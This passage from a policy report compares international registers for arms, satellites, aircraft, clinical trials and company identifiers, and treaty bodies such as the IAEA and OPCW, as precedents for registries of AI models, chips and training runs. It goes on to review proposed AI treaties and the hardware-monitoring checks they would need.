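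Other voluntary reporting has not recovered in this way. The number of states reporting under a separate UN programme on small arms fell from 120 in 2018 to 83 in 2026, despite a brief rise to 100 in 2024, according to a United Nations briefing.

The arms register's coverage looks much better by trade volume. UNODA estimates that it captures around 90% of the global arms trade, because the largest exporters report fairly consistently, and 175 states have reported at least once. However, the share can be far lower for a recent year. *Ten Years of ATT Reporting* (Stohl and Bramlett, 2025) lists the states that had reported on 2024 by October 2025, and three of the largest exporters, the United States, Russia and France, are not among them. The register also misses weapons that a country builds at home under a foreign licence, which UNIDIR describes as a growing part of the trade.

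In AI, as in the arms trade, a few countries supply most of the products. But an arms sale involves two governments, so researchers can compare the exporter's figures with the importer's. A frontier model usually has one developer, and there is no second set of records unless the company that rented out the computers also reports. Most arms-exporting governments also already have much of the information because they license the sales, whereas few governments have comparable records of AI models.

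### The Arms Trade Treaty

The treaty took longer to set up than the voluntary register. The General Assembly began work on it in 2006. Two conferences, in 2012 and 2013, failed to reach the required consensus, and Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the second. Supporters then took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by majority vote within days. It came into force in December 2014, and members filed their first annual reports in 2016.

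Treaty members, which have a legal duty to report, have done so at a higher rate than states reporting to the voluntary register. By late August 2026, they had filed 70 of the 115 reports due for 2025, or 61%, according to Nijs, who works for the treaty's secretariat. The voluntary register received 72 reports, from 37% of the UN's members. The legal duty may not explain the whole gap, because the two percentages describe different groups of states. Both will also rise as late reports arrive.

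Late filing can also create a false downward trend. Members have now filed 87% of the reports due for 2015, 73% of those for 2021 and 69% of those for 2024, but they have had much longer to complete the older years. The rate for 2021 was only 57% when the secretariat first presented it. The rates first presented for each year fell from 72% for 2015 to 54% for 2017, and have since moved between 54% and 64% with no clear trend.

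The Arms Trade Treaty's membership has also changed. Reports were due from 61 members for 2015 and from 113 for 2024. By March 2026, 68% of all members had reported on 2024, compared with 83% of the original 61, according to the ATT Working Group on Transparency and Reporting's *Chair's Report to CSP12* (2026). This implies that only about half of the newer members had reported. The secretariat explains that many of them have no established national system for controlling arms transfers.

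A better test of the legal duty is to compare how the same states report to both systems, which Stohl and Bramlett's figures for 2024 make possible. Of the 113 treaty members that had to report, 72 had filed under the treaty by October 2025, and 62 appeared in the voluntary register. Only six of the roughly 80 UN members outside the treaty had reported to the register. So most of the gap between the two reporting rates comes from the kind of state that joins the treaty, not from the duty itself. Europe, for example, has 22% of the world's states but 34% of the treaty's members, while Asia has 25% of the states and 9% of the members, according to the ATT Secretariat.

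That comparison probably understates the duty's effect, because the tick-box now lets many treaty reports count as voluntary ones too. In August 2022, before the UN had processed the first permissions, 63 states had reported under the treaty and only 40 to the register. The duty seems to have produced reports that states would not have made voluntarily, though far from all the reports due.

A government that fails to report faces no fine, and by October 2025, 23 members had never filed a required report. Of the 41 whose 2024 reports were missing, 26 were small island states or among the world's poorest countries. Stohl and Bramlett recommend trained staff, national laws that require reporting, and reminders, which would help governments that want to comply but cannot. France was also late, however, and a lack of officials is unlikely to be the reason.

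The legal duty also came with more secrecy. The treaty lets states show their reports only to other members, and the share that do so rose from 8% for 2015 to 30% for 2025. Ten states, including Brazil and China, kept their 2024 treaty reports private but published information on the same year's transfers in the voluntary register. A government may file a report because the law requires it and still not want the public to read it.

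An AI treaty could differ from the Arms Trade Treaty in who has to file. The Arms Trade Treaty relies on governments to report on themselves, and other governments are reluctant to punish those that fail to. An AI treaty could instead require each member to collect entries from its companies, which a national regulator can fine. That might produce a better filing rate within the member states. But the United States signed the Arms Trade Treaty without ratifying it, and Russia did not sign, so a large part of the arms trade is not covered by the reporting duty. An AI treaty could easily have the same gap.

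### Satellites

The UN's register of space objects began as a voluntary list, and a treaty later made registration a duty. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the General Assembly resolution of December 1961 that called on states to report their launches. The UN opened the register in 1962. Each superpower could already track much of what the other put into orbit, so a short entry revealed little new information.

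The Registration Convention took almost 15 years. France proposed a draft in 1968, and the treaty came into force in 1976. By then a separate convention had made states liable for damage caused by objects they launched, so governments had a practical reason to know which state was responsible for each satellite. UNOOSA's *United Nations Register of Objects Launched into Outer Space* describes how the register changed from an aid to discussion into a way to identify the responsible state.

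An entry covers the launching state, the object's name or number, the date and place of launch, the object's basic orbit and its general function, as the encyclopaedia article *Registration Convention* explains. The description of the function can be very vague, which makes it easier for states to register military satellites. Registration also benefits the state, which under the 1967 Outer Space Treaty keeps jurisdiction and control over the objects it registers while they are in space.

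More than 70 states are parties to the convention, and others can register voluntarily under the 1961 resolution. Kenya, Malaysia, Monaco, the Philippines and Thailand had done so in their most recent filings when the UN's space office, UNOOSA, studied registration in 2023. By then, states had registered about 92% of satellites (15,550 of almost 17,000), according to UNOOSA's *Registration of Objects Launched into Outer Space* (2023).

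The share has since dropped, to about 88% in July 2025 and about 85% in February 2026, according to UNOOSA. Some of the fall may be due to delay, because companies now launch so many satellites. If they launch 3,000 a year and states take six months to register each one, about 1,500 will be missing at any moment, even if every satellite is eventually registered. The UN adds to the delay. Five of the filings in its queue in February 2026 had been there since at least July 2025.

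The 2023 study also found gaps in registration that would not close with time alone. UNOOSA questioned officials from 46 states and the European Space Agency. Some expected another state to register the object, or had not received the details from the operating company. Others thought a student satellite, or one that had already fallen back to Earth, did not need an entry. Several struggled to decide who should register when a company had moved abroad or sold a satellite already in orbit. Officials commonly remarked that the people who wrote the treaties had not foreseen such sales.

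Some companies and regulators prevent gaps by asking about registration before the launch. The study reports that certain launch companies want to know in advance which state will register a satellite. One country enters each object in its national registry when it authorises the launch and adds the actual orbit afterwards, so it can notify the UN within about two weeks of receiving those details. Operators have a strong reason to answer questions before the launch, because they still need a rocket and a permit.

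States are much worse at providing later updates. The convention requires them to report when an object is no longer in orbit, but fewer than a third of the participating parties said they did or would. By then the operator has already launched and needs nothing more from the authorities. Once a model is on sale, AI developers could similarly neglect the twice-yearly updates that McKernon and colleagues wanted from them.

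The space register is probably the most encouraging precedent for an AI treaty, but it benefits from conditions that AI lacks. Anyone with good radar can detect a satellite, so the UN can calculate how many are missing from the register. It has no equivalent way to count models that developers have trained and kept private. A satellite is also a single object, while a model can have thousands of copies and modified versions in different countries. Deciding which state should register Northlake's model, which was trained partly in Texas and partly in Abu Dhabi, would be at least as hard as it is for a satellite with several launching states.

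### Aircraft

The International Registry of Mobile Assets, based in Ireland, records financial claims on aircraft and engines. Without it, a bank that lends money for an airliner might be unable to repossess the plane if the airline stopped paying, because the plane could be in a country whose courts did not recognise the bank's claim.

Under the Cape Town Convention of 2001 and its aircraft protocol, competing claims to an aircraft generally rank in the order they were registered. If an airline pledges the same plane to two banks and the second bank registers its claim before the first, the second has priority, even if it knew about the earlier loan. Each bank therefore has reason to register as soon as it can, without a reminder from the UN. According to the International Registry of Mobile Assets, its customers register to establish this priority.

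The registry took about 18 years to set up. A Canadian member of the governing council of UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental body that works on private law, suggested an agreement in 1988. Governments adopted the convention 13 years later, and the registry opened in March 2006, once enough of them had ratified it. Governments had to reconcile national laws on property and bankruptcy, which are old and differ a great deal. Airbus and Boeing led an industry group that helped draft the convention, because safer loans make it easier for airlines to buy planes.

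The negotiators put the rules for each type of equipment in a separate protocol, so disputes about trains or satellites could not delay the rules for aircraft. The rail protocol was adopted in 2007 but did not come into force until March 2024, even though it gives lenders the same kind of right as the aircraft protocol. A valuable registry entry is therefore not enough by itself to make governments ratify quickly. The aircraft industry was more united than the rail industry and pushed harder for ratification.

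No official figure exists for the share of eligible claims in the registry. The trade outlet 50 Sky Shades reports that it has passed one million registrations, but one plane and its engines can account for many of those over the years. Registration is optional, and a lender that leaves a claim out mainly hurts itself.

An AI developer has no similar reason to register. It already controls its model through secrecy, contracts and copyright, and it doesn't need a public entry to defeat a rival claim. Governments could create a benefit, such as some protection from lawsuits for developers of registered models, but they would have to negotiate it first. The aircraft registry also requires only facts that help the registrant. A bank gladly enters its claim on a plane, but it would not volunteer a list of the plane's faults. Similarly, a developer that registered in return for some legal right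 might gladly provide its model's name but be reluctant to provide its worst test results.

### Clinical trials

Journal editors, who had no power to make law, created the rule that filled the main register of medical studies. In 2004 New York's attorney general sued the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, accusing it of hiding unfavourable studies of an antidepressant in children. That September, a committee of editors from journals including *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* announced that they would publish a trial only if researchers had put it on a public register. The rule covered trials that began enrolling patients from July 2005 and gave older trials until that September to register.

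A suitable register, ClinicalTrials.gov, already existed. The US government had opened it in 2000 under a 1997 law that required researchers to list trials of drugs for serious diseases but set no penalty for failing to do so.

*Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (Zarin, Tse and Ide, 2005) tracked registrations around the editors' deadline. The number of registered trials rose by 73%, from 13,153 on 20 May to 22,714 on 11 October. The entries also became more informative, as the share of company trials that named a main outcome (the result by which researchers would judge the treatment) rose from 66% to 76%.

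The study had no comparison group, and drug companies were under pressure from courts and politicians at the same time. But the timing fits the editors' deadline closely, and the 1997 law had never produced a jump of that size. The editors were withholding something nearly every researcher needed, because publication matters to companies that want doctors to trust a drug and to academics who want jobs.

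Registration is still far from complete. *Registration of Published Randomized Trials* (Trinquart, Dunn and Bourgeois, 2018) combined earlier studies and found that researchers had registered about half of published trials, and only a fifth before the trial started. Many journals did not adopt the rule or did not enforce it. The estimate excludes unpublished trials, so the true share could be lower.

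By contrast, sponsors have often been late in posting results to the same database. A US law of 2007 requires many of them to do so, usually within a year of finishing a trial, with large fines for those that do not. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, found that sponsors had met the deadline for only about 41% of trials. The government had not imposed any of the fines. By the time results are due, a researcher may already have published and have less to gain from filling in another form.

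AI developers do not depend on journals, because they can announce a model on their own website and sell it the same day. The nearest equivalents to journal editors are large business customers, app stores and the companies that rent out computing power. McKernon and colleagues propose giving customers this role. But Microsoft, Google and Amazon are among the most important cloud providers, and all three build AI models or invest heavily in companies that do, so they have more to lose by turning away an unregistered model than a journal editor has by turning away an unregistered trial.

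The editors also avoided a long international negotiation. They only had to agree with each other on what a good entry contained, and they accepted any public register that met their criteria. Researchers in different countries could therefore use different databases, which the World Health Organization later linked through a common search page.

### Company identifiers

When the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, regulators and other banks struggled to work out who had lent how much to which part of it. Lehman had thousands of subsidiaries, and different databases listed the same company under different names and codes. Financial firms had discussed a common code for years without agreeing on one.

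In November 2011 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, asked the Financial Stability Board to design the Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code linked to a public entry with a company's legal name, address and other basic facts. Regulators set up an oversight committee in January 2013 and a permanent foundation in June 2014. They did not need a treaty because they could require the code in rules they already enforced.

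A company that does not trade in financial markets has little reason to buy a legal entity identifier (LEI) and pay to renew it each year. The number of LEIs rose sharply when regulators made them a condition of trading. EU rules that took effect in January 2018 barred investment firms from carrying out many trades for clients without one, a policy known as "no LEI, no trade". The number of LEIs worldwide roughly doubled during 2017 as companies prepared for the deadline. Regulators still had to give firms six extra months because many clients had not applied in time.

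More than 2.5 million companies and funds now have a code, a small fraction of the world's companies. The Financial Stability Board's *Thematic Review on Implementation of the Legal Entity Identifier* (2019) found high coverage in derivatives and securities markets, where regulators asked for the code, and low coverage elsewhere. Many holders let their entries lapse when nobody requires them to renew.

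An AI registry could copy this approach most easily for a minimal entry, which would be no more sensitive than a company's address. Security measures and test results are more sensitive, and the G20 never had to persuade banks to publish anything comparable. Financial regulators also already controlled access to the markets and had a recent crisis to motivate them. Few countries have an authority that can stop the sale of an AI model. The G20's members also include the United States and China, which hold very different positions on global governance of AI.

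### Why some registers fill and others fade

The table compares the five registers. The times run from the first formal proposal or decision to the date the register opened or the new rule took effect.

| Register | Who asked for it | Time taken | Legal form | What an entry gives | Share registered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional arms | European governments and Japan | 16 months | UN resolution, voluntary | Credit for openness | 37% of UN members for 2025 by August 2026; around 90% of trade by volume |
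| Space objects | United States and Soviet Union, later France | Under a year as a voluntary list; almost 15 years to the treaty | Resolution, then treaty | Fulfils a duty and supports the state's jurisdiction | About 85% of objects |
| Aircraft claims | UNIDROIT and the aircraft industry | About 18 years | Treaty; registration optional | Priority over other creditors | No official figure |
| Clinical trials | Journal editors | 10 months, using an existing database | Editors' rule, later backed by laws | Access to major journals | About half of published trials |
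| Legal Entity Identifier | G20 leaders | 31 months to a permanent foundation | Regulators' rules in each country | Permission to trade | High in derivatives and securities markets, low elsewhere |

Registrants in these fields have filed for three broad reasons. Banks register aircraft loans to gain a right, states report under the Arms Trade Treaty to fulfil a duty, and most reports to the arms register were originally a gesture of goodwill. Registering trials and company codes combines elements of the first two reasons, because someone the registrants depend on requires an entry before they can publish or trade.

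Legal force explains less of the pattern than one might expect. The Arms Trade Treaty is binding on its members, yet more than a third of the latest reports were missing almost three months after the deadline. The journal editors had no legal power over researchers, who still registered more than 9,500 trials in under five months, because the editors could check whether each trial was registered and reject the paper if it wasn't. A treaty can do the same by requiring national officials to check for an entry before they issue a permit, as some states already do with satellites.

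Registrants also pay most attention to an entry while they still need something from it. Researchers register trials to get published but often miss the deadline for reporting results, and states register satellites but rarely report their return to Earth. An AI registry that depended on a check before release would probably have good information about each model at release but much less about what happened to it later.

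Five cases that differ in so many other ways cannot prove the point. A bank's claim on a plane is less sensitive than a weapons purchase, which may partly explain why the successful registers did well. The comparison also leaves out registers that never opened. The before-and-after evidence from trials and company codes is stronger, because in both cases the form stayed much the same while the consequences of not filing it changed.

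Voluntary registers can still be a useful start. The space register ran for 14 years before a treaty made filing mandatory, and by then governments were used to it. The Arms Trade Treaty built on the arms register's weapon categories and reporting form. Both registers began with short entries that most governments could provide without much trouble.

A condition only works on people who want what it controls. A company can avoid the editors' condition if it never means to publish its trial, and a firm that never trades doesn't need a code. Similarly, a check at the point of sale would miss an AI model that its developer uses only internally.

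## How do registries compare with treaty-based bodies?

Unlike a registry, a treaty-based body can send inspectors to check its members' reports and can refer false ones to other governments. Such powers take a long time to negotiate. Governments took about 17 years to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check a country's entire civil nuclear programme, and about as long to create the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whereas the UN opened its arms register in 16 months. Several detailed proposals for an AI treaty nevertheless follow the treaty-based model and include a register of chips or training runs.

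Registries and treaty bodies overlap, so governments don't have to choose between them. Both agencies keep large registers of the places they inspect. Some registries are also based on treaties, including the UN's satellite register, though no inspector checks its entries. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 likewise bans a whole class of weapons but created no agency to check that members had given them up.

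The table compares a registry that has no treaty behind it, the UN arms register, with the two agencies.

| | UN arms register | Nuclear agency (IAEA) | Chemical agency (OPCW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | None; the General Assembly asks states to report | Binding on states with a safeguards agreement | Binding on all 193 members |
| Verification | None, though outsiders can compare exporters' and importers' figures | Inspectors, cameras, seals and laboratory samples | Inspectors at declared sites; members can also demand a surprise inspection elsewhere |
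| Response to breach | A gap in the published list | The agency's board can report the state to the UN Security Council | Members can suspend the state's rights and refer the case to the UN |
| Amendment | A new resolution | Two-thirds of members must accept a change to the statute | One vote against blocks an amendment; technical changes are easier |
| Funding | A small part of the UN's budget | Compulsory contributions, over €400 million a year for all the agency's work | Compulsory contributions, around €80 million a year |
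| Withdrawal | A state stops filing | Three months' notice under the Non-Proliferation Treaty | 90 days' notice |
| Time to set up | 16 months | 43 months to open; about 17 years to comprehensive safeguards | About 17 years |

The treaty-based agencies are harder to change than the UN arms register. The General Assembly can change the register with a single vote. In 1999 the IAEA's members voted to enlarge its board from 35 seats to 43, but 25 years later too few had ratified the change for it to take effect.

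### How governments built the nuclear agency

The first American plan for nuclear energy, the Baruch Plan of 1946, would have put all dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and one of them concludes that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

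President Eisenhower asked for much less in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, which proposed an agency to help countries use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. A conference at UN headquarters approved its statute in 1956, and the agency opened in July 1957. It could open that quickly partly because the statute left most of the inspection rules for later. The offer of help also gave countries without reactors a reason to join. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) counts 178 members, equal to 92% of the UN's membership.

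The agency's first inspection rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, greatly expanded their scope. Its members without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire any and to accept the agency's checks, called "safeguards", on all their nuclear material. Governments agreed on a model text for these comprehensive safeguards in 1971.

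The checks resemble a stocktaking. Each state declares how much nuclear material it has at each facility, reports every later delivery and shipment, and counts the stock at regular intervals. The agency then does a simple sum:

Material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − stock found at the count

Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kilograms of plutonium, receives 50 and ships 40. Its books should show 210. If the count comes to 209.5, half a kilogram is unaccounted for. Large plants almost always have some discrepancy, because instruments are imprecise and material sticks to pipes. Inspectors therefore ask whether ordinary error could explain it. Their benchmark for plutonium is 8 kilograms, roughly the amount someone might need to make a bomb.

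Inspectors check the state's own figures by weighing and sampling items that they choose themselves. They use cameras and seals to see whether anyone has moved material between visits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, 23,000 seals and 700 declared facilities.

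This system was good at detecting whether declared material had gone missing, but poor at finding material that a state had never declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret weapons programme while the agency was regularly checking its declared stocks. Iraq's entries could be accurate and still leave out the most important part of its programme. The agency now distinguishes between a correct declaration, in which everything listed is accurate, and a complete one, which omits nothing.

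The agency did better in North Korea. In 1992 the government declared a very small amount of plutonium, but laboratory analysis of the inspectors' samples suggested it had produced more. Other governments supplied satellite images of suspicious buildings, and the agency demanded a special inspection. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT. It suspended that decision, but left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, despite the threat of sanctions. The inspectors had shown that the declaration was false, but they had no way to make the country comply. A registry clerk could not have shown even that the declaration was false.

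The Additional Protocol of 1997 was the response to both cases. States that accept it must declare much more, including uranium mines, nuclear research and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more locations at short notice and look for traces of undeclared work. By June 2025, 144 states had accepted it, according to Scher and colleagues. Building this system took more than 43 years from Eisenhower's speech, with each stage adding what the previous one had left out.

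The NPT does not require comprehensive safeguards in the five countries it recognises as nuclear powers, and they let inspectors into only the civilian sites they offer. The same exemption would be a serious flaw in an AI treaty. An AI agency on those terms might inspect Germany and Brazil thoroughly while the United States and China decided which of their own data centres it could see.

### The chemical agency and the value of inspection

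The chemical agency applies the same rules to every member, including the United States and Russia, which declared by far the largest stockpiles. In 1980 the UN's disarmament forum in Geneva, which then had about 40 members, set up a working group on chemical weapons. The group made slow progress for most of the decade, mostly because of disputes over inspection. Belfield notes that Soviet objections to visits by foreign inspectors held up arms control during the Cold War. Moscow accepted the principle of such visits in 1987, and Iraq's gas attacks on Iranian soldiers and Kurdish civilians gave other governments a new reason to finish. Negotiators completed the text of the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992, but it did not take effect until April 1997, after enough states had ratified it.

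A 40-member forum is small by UN standards, but even two parties can take a long time to agree on inspections and limits. Scher and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before signing the first START treaty, a 1991 agreement that limited their long-range nuclear weapons.

Within 30 days of joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state must declare any chemical weapons it holds, where they are, and which factories have made them. It must also declare civilian plants that produce or use certain quantities of listed chemicals, since many of these chemicals also go into ordinary products such as plastics and pesticides. Inspectors then compare the stock at weapons depots with the declaration and watch the weapons being destroyed at destruction plants. Each year they also choose civilian plants to inspect, most of which belong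 to private companies. Members have declared 97 weapons factories, and in July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the declared stockpiles.

Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory. The accused state has no right to refuse, and the agency's council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. No member had used this power by 2025, perhaps because the accuser would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing.

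Governments negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention in about three years, without providing for inspections. The Soviet Union joined, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, and members had no inspectors who could have found it. In the 1990s they tried to add a system of checks, but the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against it because it feared for its trade secrets, as Belfield recounts, and the talks collapsed in 2001. Adding inspections to a finished agreement can be as hard as negotiating them at the start.

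Inspection does not explain all of the difference, because microbes are also easier to hide than tonnes of nerve agent. Nor has inspection stopped all cheating on chemical weapons. Syria joined in 2013 and declared a stockpile, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. The agency's experts found gaps in the declaration, and its investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons after joining. In 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights. A list would only have recorded Syria's declaration, whereas the agency had staff who could check it, and its members had an agreed way to respond.

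The chemical agency also has to keep a list up to date, as an AI registry would. In March 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a type of nerve agent that the convention's lists did not name. Members agreed in November 2019 to add it and related chemicals. The change, the first to the lists since 1997, used the easier procedure for technical changes and took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. AI thresholds would probably need revision much more often.

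### AI treaties that contain a register

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals made since 2023 and found that most would regulate any model trained with more than a set amount of compute. The suggested thresholds range from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, all below the 10^26 that McKernon and colleagues chose for national registries, so these treaties would cover many more models.

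The three proposals below differ in what they would list and in which countries would have to join first.

#### Belfield's chip registry and agency

Belfield proposes a registry of the most advanced AI chips. Each chip would have a unique identifier, either digital or physically part of the chip, and companies would report every change of owner from the factory to the data centre and finally to destruction. Reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to start. Belfield estimates that the registry would cover fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips.

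Such a registry would let auditors do the same calculation as nuclear safeguards inspectors. A data centre that started the year with 100,000 chips, received 20,000 and scrapped 5,000 should hold 115,000. Chips can be counted individually, so measurement error could not explain a gap. If some were missing, the last company on record would be responsible for them, which would give each owner a reason to be careful about its buyers. Auditors would visit factories, dealers and data centres at random. They would not need to check every chip, because a frontier training run uses so many that even a sample would probably reveal a large diversion.

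A separate International AI Agency would write safety standards, monitor developers and data centres, and help other countries benefit from AI. Belfield expects it to begin with published documents and remote checks, and to inspect sites in person only much later. A Secure Chips Agreement would link the two parts by having members refuse to sell large quantities of advanced chips to any state that did not meet the agency's standards. Chips go out of date within a few years, so a country could not simply stockpile them and then ignore the agency.

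The first members would be the United States and the allies that dominate chip production: Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield thinks an agency without China is more likely, because of American fears of espionage and Chinese anger over export controls. Leaving China out makes the first agreement easier to reach, but China could reasonably see the agency as a way to preserve an American lead, the same weakness that defeated the Baruch Plan. Belfield concedes that the scheme could also look unfair to large buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but argues that it would at least give excluded countries a way to regain access to chips. China would have less reason to want that access as its own chip industry grew.

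#### The MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that believes AI much more capable than people would probably cause human extinction. They have drafted a full treaty to prevent anyone from building such AI. Readers who do not share that belief may find the treaty far too strict, but its international register is the most detailed of the three.

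The register would cover any group of connected or co-located chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each state would have to move all such clusters into declared facilities and submit a list with their location, type, number, serial numbers where available, and network connections. It would have to update the list at least every 90 days. Moving any AI chips would normally require 14 days' notice and approval, and even broken chips would stay on the register until officials had certified their destruction.

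Training runs would also need an entry. Under the draft, states would have to report any run above 10^22 operations before it began, together with its code and data, and ban runs above 10^24. The ban on further training of existing models would start at 10^23. Because of the limit on chips, someone with an unregistered cluster could train a small model but would find it impractical to train a prohibited one. Scher and colleagues assume that 16 H100s, working at half their top speed in a low-precision number format, perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. At that rate, they would reach 10^22 operations in about a week but need two years to reach 10^24.

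These limits would stop working if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take 10^22 in a little over four years. In the 27 months it took to update the chemical lists, the compute needed would fall about twelvefold. The draft would therefore ban much research on better algorithms, which is the most intrusive part of the plan. It would also let the head of the treaty's technical body change a threshold immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China would have to approve the change.

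These two countries would have to join first. They would form the executive council and pay for the regular budget, and either could veto any decision or amendment. Other states could suggest changes but would have no vote. This would keep negotiations small, but most of the world would be asked to accept inspections under rules that two governments had written.

The technical body would coordinate the checks, with permanent monitoring at declared sites. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each larger training run in writing, and each country would also use its own intelligence services to look for cheating. Military data centres would not be exempt, though inspectors might have less physical access there. A state could leave with 12 months' notice but would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. As a last resort, members could use force against a project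 that threatened to produce superintelligence.

The draft copies its challenge inspections from the chemical convention, but both members of the initial council, the United States and China, must agree to each one. Either country could therefore block an inspection on its own territory, whereas a suspected state in the chemical agency needs the support of three-quarters of the council to do so. These are the two countries that matter most, and if either refused an inspection of an undeclared site, the other would have to rely on its own intelligence.

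Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. They suggest working towards one in stages, starting with declarations and confidential information exchanges between the United States and China.

#### The conditional treaty

Scholefield and colleagues propose something closer to ordinary product safety. Developers could keep building more capable models unless public evaluators found the risk unacceptable, in which case the developer's government would have to make sure the work stopped.

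Scholefield and colleagues' plan has no single central register, but it would collect the information needed for one. Cloud companies would report how much compute each customer used, and buyers and sellers would report trade in AI hardware. A regulator could then work out who was training a model above a threshold set by national AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models. The institutes would also test models during development, with access to their inner workings. Private auditors would check each developer's security and management.

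The treaty would need both the United States and China as members to work, and it would ideally cover military models. Deciding who would check the American and Chinese models is difficult. Scholefield and colleagues cite research suggesting that some tests require security clearance, so an institute may be able to run them only on models from its own country. Each government would then mostly test its own companies' models, and the others would have to accept its results. They add that an international institution might carry out inspections instead, to reduce suspicion between states.

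A cheaper arrangement is to inspect governments instead of companies. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed this in 2023, and Belfield discusses it, as do Scholefield and colleagues. An international organisation, modelled on those for civil aviation and shipping, would certify that a country enforced agreed standards, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. The organisation would need fewer inspectors, but it would have to judge whether a national regulator was honest as well as competent.

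### The dispute over the nuclear comparison

All three plans borrow from nuclear history, and many specialists think the comparison is misleading. Hatz's review brings together the main objections.

One objection to comparing AI with nuclear weapons is that software is easy to copy. A country that wants a bomb has to obtain uranium or plutonium, which is rare, heavy and radioactive, while a thief can send a trained model around the world in hours. Belfield replies that although the finished model may be intangible, making it requires physical resources. Frontier training needs enormous data centres and chips from a very concentrated industry. Each item under nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in AI chip production have only one to three.

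This is a good answer for new models but not for existing ones, because a chip register cannot recover a model once someone has stolen or published it. Nuclear material poses no closely similar problem. Chips are also harder to detect than uranium because they give off no radiation. The answer depends on frontier training continuing to need huge amounts of compute in a few places, an assumption that Belfield states openly.

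Private ownership doesn't rule out inspection, though critics point out that private companies lead in AI, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from the start. The chemical agency already inspects private factories, and the United States passed a law in 1998 to make its companies comply. Most American nuclear power stations are private too, and Scher and colleagues note that the national regulator keeps two resident inspectors at each. But the failure of the biological talks shows that a worried industry can help to prevent inspection, and AI developers have at least as much reason as drug companies to fear losing their secrets.

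A harder objection is that governments don't agree about the danger of AI. After Hiroshima, nobody doubted what a nuclear weapon could do. Belfield argues that tests of new models will supply the missing evidence about AI. Test results can show that a model helps with cyberattacks, but they may not persuade a government to accept limits in exchange for a rival doing the same. According to one study in Hatz's review, the NPT became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both gained from keeping nuclear weapons from other countries. The study argues that a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what stability would mean. The American position at the Security Council in 2026 suggests that they don't have one yet.

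Hatz thinks the comparison can be useful even where it fails, because it gives researchers a vocabulary, shows them past mistakes, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This is a convincing defence of the research, but a negotiator drafting an inspection clause needs a closer match. The chemical agency may be closer, since it deals with private companies and with products that have many ordinary uses. It also inspects the great powers on the same terms as other countries.

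### Which checks are ready

The plans also depend on some technology that does not exist. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways to monitor or control AI hardware and finds that those a treaty would need most are the least developed. The EU, the United States and Britain have relied on developers' own figures for training compute and have no independent technical way to verify them.

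The simplest checks are available now. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, for billing. Software can also recognise AI training from patterns in power and network use, with 95% accuracy in one set of tests, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Power use alone can reveal a large computing site, but not whether the site is training an AI model or simulating the climate.

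Large chip sites are much easier to find than small ones. Scher and colleagues consider sites with 100,000 advanced chips easy to find and those with 10,000 probably manageable. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. At 700 watts each, 100,000 H100s draw 70 megawatts before cooling, while 16 draw about 11 kilowatts, which many ordinary buildings can supply. The MIRI draft's register would therefore rely heavily on sales records and informants for its smallest entries.

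Chips that reliably count their own operations, and can prove the result to an outsider, need much more work. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years before enough are in use. If manufacturers had begun in earnest in April 2026, when Ansari's paper appeared, enough chips would be in use between late 2031 and 2034. Ansari warns that chip production may become less concentrated over a similar period, which would make such controls harder to impose. Inspectors would only need to be able to tell that someone had tried to tamper with a chip, as with the IAEA's seals, so the chips would not have to be tamper-proof.

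Until chips have monitoring devices, a treaty would have to rely on inspectors at the site, as the nuclear and chemical agencies did at first. A chip register could shorten the wait. Scher and colleagues think engineers could add the devices to existing chips within one or two years of the technology being ready, provided that governments already know where the chips are.

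## Does a wider membership give a fuller register?

Adding members makes a register fuller only if they host frontier AI and file entries for it. Most countries host very little. About 82% of the world's AI computing power is in the United States and China, so a register that included every country except those two could cover at most about 18% of that computing power.

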